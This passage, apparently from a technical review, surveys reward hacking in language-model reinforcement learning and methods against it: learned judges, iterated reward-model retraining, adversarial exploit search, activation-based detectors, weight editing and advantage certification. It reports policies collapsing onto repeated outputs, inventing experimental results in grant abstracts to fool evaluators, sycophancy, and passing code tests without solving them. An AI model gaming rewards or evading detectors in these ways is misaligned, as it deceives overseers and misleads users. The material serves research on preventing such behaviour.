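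The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of the policy's 128 outputs were about Pacific oysters and microplastics. They differed in wording and invented measurements, and two that the researchers picked at random both earned the full reward. With a judge that kept training, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

The formula for the best discriminator shows why updating the judge helps. If 98% of the policy's abstracts are about oysters, compared with 0.1% of the references, the best judge scores an oyster abstract at about 0.001, however well written it is. A fixed judge that scores one generated abstract at a time cannot detect the repetition. In this case, the designers wanted the judge to learn how the policy's outputs differ from the references.

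However, the comparison changes several things at once. The fixed judge was a different model, compared abstracts in pairs, and had never been trained on the references. To isolate the effect of updating the judge, the researchers would have had to train RAL's judge for a while, then freeze it and continue training the policy.

An updated judge can also fail by forgetting earlier tricks, as a GAN's discriminator can. Cai and colleagues tested this by removing the store of all the policy's past answers, which normally supplies half of the judge's examples. Accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5B model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, a bigger drop than from removing any other part of the method. After about 300 steps, the judge's own reward began to swing widely. The policy appeared to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, and the judge eventually defaulted to declaring ties.

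### Grant abstracts

The last RAL experiment had no checker. The policy, Qwen3-32B, had to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant from its title. The judge had 235 billion parameters, and the references were about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 financial year.

Bou and colleagues measured success by showing evaluators a real and a generated abstract for the same title and asking which was generated. The evaluators were five language models and people who had or were working towards a PhD in a biomedical field. The table shows the percentage of comparisons they got wrong, so 50% means they did no better than guessing.

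| Writer of the generated abstract | Language models fooled, % | People fooled, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before RAL | at most 4 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B after supervised fine-tuning | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 35 | 55 |

RAL changed the language models' verdicts a lot. The policy had trained against a different judge from these five, so it had learned more than that judge's quirks. The effect on people is less certain, because the 55% has a margin of error of nine points either way and the same model had already fooled them 44% of the time before training.

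The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered during training, while its accuracy on stored ones stayed high. This suggests that the policy kept producing new kinds of abstracts that the judge misclassified, and that the judge could still classify the old kinds correctly. This result is weaker evidence for storing old outputs than Cai and colleagues' test, because Bou and colleagues did not also run the experiment without stored outputs.

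An abstract can fool experts without being high quality. Before any training, Qwen3-32B fooled the experts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 did. It probably wasn't proposing better science than those much stronger models. More likely, the stronger models' abstracts had a recognisable style. The experts were also asked where an abstract came from, not which project deserved funding.

Bou and colleagues noticed that the policy's later abstracts were more coherent. Their hypotheses followed from preliminary findings, and their experiments were designed to test those hypotheses. But the policy was given only a title, so it had no findings to report. One abstract, about a treatment for acute kidney injury, states that the applicants' nanomedicine had already worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in development. This abstract fooled all five language models and most human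 readers. Real abstracts often describe promising early results, so source labels reward the policy for inventing some. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge, so that the judge could at least compare the abstract's claims with the evidence.

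## Preference reward models updated as the policy improves

Most reward models for open-ended answers learn from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These choices label quality, unlike the source labels used to train the judges in RAL. The rejected answer serves as the negative example, although it may be only slightly worse than the chosen one.

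### The pairwise loss

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer y⁺.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The gradient on each score is larger when the scores are swapped (0.73 against 0.27), so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. This loss is the same as the dense retriever's loss with a single negative.

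Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. Likewise, a feature that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether that feature is good.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its score almost always rises, but its quality as people would judge it rises only for a while and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimization.

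Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

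They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy, averaged over the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) when they generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest
- d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. At d = 4 the gold score is back to zero, although the proxy's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the first formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

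Random errors explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, where quality and noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1, but expected quality still rises with the score. The fall in quality must therefore have another cause. One likely cause is that the proxy's errors grow as the policy's answers become less like those in the comparisons.

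Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a newer scaling law that includes the amount of preference data and closely fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

### Retraining on the latest answers

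The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy, a small language model, answered 1,000 instructions twice. A 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on those choices.

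In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, even when the reward model had trained only on the latest comparisons. There were no more comparisons in that round than in the first, so the gain came from using newer answers. Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still, but a sample of them no larger than one round was only slightly better than the latest round alone. The extra benefit therefore probably came mostly from having more data, and little of it from keeping examples of old mistakes.

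The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The best results also required restarting the policy from the original model in every round. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy never recovered from its early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

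In this experiment the gold model decides which answer is worse. In practice people would decide, and a persuasive wrong answer could mislead them. Comparisons also fail when both answers share a flaw, because the flaw cancels out of the loss. Shared flaws become more likely as a policy settles into one way of answering.

Each new policy could find new ways to exploit its reward model, so the experiment covered hacking that was absent from the training data. However, the final evaluation was not independent, because the same gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the policies. Any consistent error in that model would have counted as quality.

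Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, report a less encouraging result. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations. With the original reward model, the policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 while its reward kept rising.

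In a related run, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. These targeted 20 behaviours that a language model had identified as seemingly over-rewarded by the reward model. The rejected reply in each new pair showed at least one of the behaviours, while the preferred reply showed none and had a high score from the original reward model. When a policy was trained on the retrained reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the behaviours it exploited were new. The retrained model's accuracy on the usual test comparisons had hardly changed (78.6%, compared with 78.5%), so that test revealed neither the old weaknesses nor the new ones.

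Here a language model decides which replies are bad by checking them against a list. Many of the listed behaviours are harmless in one reply and become a problem only when they appear in most replies, so some rejected replies may have been better than the preferred ones. Choosing preferred replies by the original model's scores could also have preserved its other errors. This was a single round of retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw gains over about three rounds.

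### Searching for overrated answers

Waiting for the policy to exploit the reward model wastes a training run. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for its mistakes in advance. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy on the reward

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

as long as R₁ is above its average for the original policy's answers to that prompt. R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model, and λ is about 10. An answer that scores 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂ earns 11, while one that scores 2 and 1 earns −8. The search therefore favours answers that only the first model likes.

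Adv-RM adds each answer it finds to the training data as the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer with an above-average score. Nobody reads the pairs first, so R₂'s scores effectively determine which answers are labeled bad. If both models overrate an answer, the search will miss it. If R₂ underrates a good but unusual answer, that answer becomes a false negative.

To check the assumption that the adversarial answer is worse, Bukharin and colleagues had four people judge 50 pairs for each of three leading reward models. The annotators agreed with it in all the pairs for one model, but in only 83% and 79% for the other two. Disagreement between reward models is informative about quality only when it is extreme. In a test with a gold model, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for the adversarial answers but just −0.05 for ordinary ones.

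Retraining on these pairs let policies improve for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. In the test with a gold model, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. About 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best, and adding more made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and a further round of training brought little gain. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

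Bukharin and colleagues also trained on real preference data and had two language models judge the policies. Neither model had played a part in the training, so the evaluation was fairly independent. New kinds of hacking could also appear, because an ordinary policy searches differently from the adversarial one, but the researchers did not separate these from the kinds in the adversarial pairs.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, also train a policy to find exploits, which they call the Hacker. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, the Auditor, on its internal activations. The positives are answers that people preferred in the original data. To choose negatives from the Hacker's answers, the method computes

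(1 − C) · G.

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, in activation space. In this example, the result is 0.2 if C is 0.9 and 1.8 if C is 0.1, and the higher result marks the answer as a likely exploit.

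A formula therefore decides which answers are bad, and it could label a better answer of a new kind as bad, since such an answer might also score highly and lie in an unusual direction. The filter mattered surprisingly little in these experiments. The detector's AUROC was 0.82 with it and 0.74 when every Hacker answer counted as a negative, probably because the Hacker produced few good answers with high scores. Of the 305 high-scoring code answers that Beigi and colleagues analysed, 303 were exploits. A policy that is really improving would produce many more good answers that are wrongly labelled as negatives.

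After this stage, the researchers freeze the detector and train an ordinary policy. They multiply the reward for each answer by A^γ, where A is the detector's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. With γ = 2, an answer keeps 79% of its reward if A is 0.89 and 4% if A is 0.21. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing a program's tests without solving the problem.

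| Method | Sycophancy, % | Helpfulness score | Gaming, % | Problems solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Separate detector | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The last two rows use the same source of negatives, yet the detector did much better on every measure. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix, while the detector monitors the policy continuously. That can't fully explain the difference, because the detector is also fixed while the policy trains. The detector may also have done better because it trained alongside a Hacker that kept changing to evade it, or because it uses activations, which contain more information than the final score.

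They also tested it on kinds of hacking absent from its training. A detector trained only on sycophancy cut average answer length in a summarising task from 347 tokens to 178, almost as much as one trained on excessive length (162). The sycophancy detector reduced gaming only from 61% to 48%, whereas a detector trained on code reduced it to 20%. Protection therefore transferred well between two similar problems and poorly to a different one. The evaluators, which included hidden program tests and GPT-4, were mostly independent of the reward model, although the researchers had also used task-specific measures to check the detector's positives.

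### Edited copies of good answers

It takes less work to start with an existing answer and damage it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this for search models and reward models. They made small random changes to characters and words, replaced words using the model's gradients, or inserted unrelated sentences. If the edited copy scores higher than the original, training adds a penalty proportional to the square of the difference. For example, if the score rises from 1 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25 before weighting. There is no penalty if the score stays the same or falls.

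The rule that such an edit never improves an answer will sometimes be wrong, since deleting a redundant word can help. But the penalty allows the two versions to score equally, so a harmless edit does less damage than it would as the rejected answer in a preference pair. The reward model also gains nothing from scoring every edited text low, which should weaken the shortcut that altered captions created for CLIP.

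To test the reward models, the researchers edited rejected answers for up to 512 steps, trying to make them outscore the preferred ones. The table's last column instead gives the share of sentence insertions that raised a good answer's score.

| Training | Random edits succeed, % | Gradient-guided edits succeed, % | Edits proposed by a language model succeed, % | Insertions raise the score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
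| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Edits proposed by a language model, which none of the methods trained on, still succeeded almost every time. Combined training did make them harder to find, raising the average number of steps from 49 to 83. Redwood Research's injury classifier also became harder to fool but remained unreliable.

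Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B policies and had Gemini 3 Flash, which had no role in training, compare the policies' answers. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy from combined training at medium strength won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

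Raising the strength of adversarial training from medium to high brought no clear further gain, and neither setting's policies won significantly more often. Policies stayed closer to the original model when their reward model had trained on edits. The researchers take this as a sign of less reward hacking, but they did not track the judge's verdicts during training, which would have shown whether quality peaked and then fell.

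*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses more careful edits. Two lawyers prepared good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single serious flaw, keeping almost the same length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs, so people made the final decision about which answer was bad. However, a model had rewritten every bad answer, which could leave artifacts.

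HARVE edits the reward model's final weights without retraining it. In many reward models, the final score is r = w · h, where h is a list of features of the answer and w, the reward head, is a list of weights. For each selected kind of flaw, HARVE takes the training pairs in which the flawed answer scores higher than the good one and averages the change in h from the good answer to the flawed one. It then subtracts from w a multiple α of the part of w that lies along these average directions.

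Suppose a good answer has h = (1, 0), its flawed copy has h = (0.4, 0.8), and w = (2, 3). The good answer scores 2 and the flawed copy scores 3.2. The change in h is (−0.6, 0.8), and the part of w along it is (−0.72, 0.96). Subtracting this part once (α = 1) gives w = (2.72, 2.04), and both answers then score 2.72. With α = 1.25, w becomes (2.9, 1.8), and the good answer scores 2.9 and the flawed copy 2.6. Setting α to 1 therefore removes the reward for the average flaw, and a larger α turns it into a penalty. Liu and colleagues selected values from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models.

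HARVE raised the average share of pairs ranked correctly from 62% to 86% on the kinds of flaw it targeted, while fine-tuning reached 70%. Fine-tuning had only about 160 of these pairs to learn from, mixed with general preference data, so the result doesn't show that HARVE would beat fine-tuning on thousands of such pairs.

Both methods were tested on two groups of flaws that were absent from their training. On answers to a slightly different question, HARVE raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 72.5%. On polished answers with hidden errors, it lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 78.7%, while the better fine-tuning mixture raised it to 81.0%. HARVE also improved results on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark, but this test was not fully independent because RM-Bench had influenced the choice of α. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited reward models, so nobody knows how long the improvement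 would last as policy training exposed new weaknesses.

### Limiting the policy instead

Another approach is to leave the reward model's errors uncorrected and try to keep the policy from exploiting them. The most common method subtracts a KL penalty, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), from the reward, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the current and initial policies give to the answer. If the policy has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was initially and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't raise the score a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

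Another method uses an ensemble of reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree. If three models score an answer 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2, but a cautious rule might use the minimum, 0. Ensembles fail when every model makes the same mistake, which is likely if they all learned from the same comparisons.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only one reward model. As in RAL, training compares a group of answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus that average, so the harmful errors are those that give the advantage the wrong sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward head would have to change to reverse the sign:

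Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the answer's features from the group's average).

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. With ε = 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 2 has Δ = 0.25 and keeps 60% of its advantage. If its advantage were only 0.1, Δ would be 0.05 and the multiplier −1, so training would make the answer less likely instead of more likely.

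The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. TL;DR is a summarising task, AlpacaFarm contains general instructions, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Training | TL;DR, Pythia 1B, % | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B, % | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B, % | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
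| Ordinary | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training did badly. On TL;DR with the 1.5B model it made no difference, while a rival method that keeps the policy near familiar answers reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO also still needed a KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed when the penalty's weight, β, was very small. The method doesn't target particular kinds of reward hacking, so it could in principle work against new ones. But Ono and colleagues used the gold model both to choose every method's settings and to compare the methods. Designers without a gold model would have to choose the settings some other way.

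Baldo and colleagues limit specific behaviours instead of how far the policy moves overall. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and may describe one behaviour that the reward model seems to overvalue. A second language model checks every new answer for the behaviours on the current list, and each one it finds lowers the answer's reward by 0.5 points. The reward model doesn't change, so it can't learn the wrong lesson from these examples.

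In the counselling task, the final benchmark score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. In creative writing, where nearly every story had come to contain the word "galactic", the scores were 60.5 with the penalties and 54.8 without them. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, but another judge, Kimi K3, rated the penalised policy higher by a similar margin. The method responded to kinds of hacking that nobody had listed beforehand, but only after they had appeared in several answers and only if the language model identified them as undesirable.
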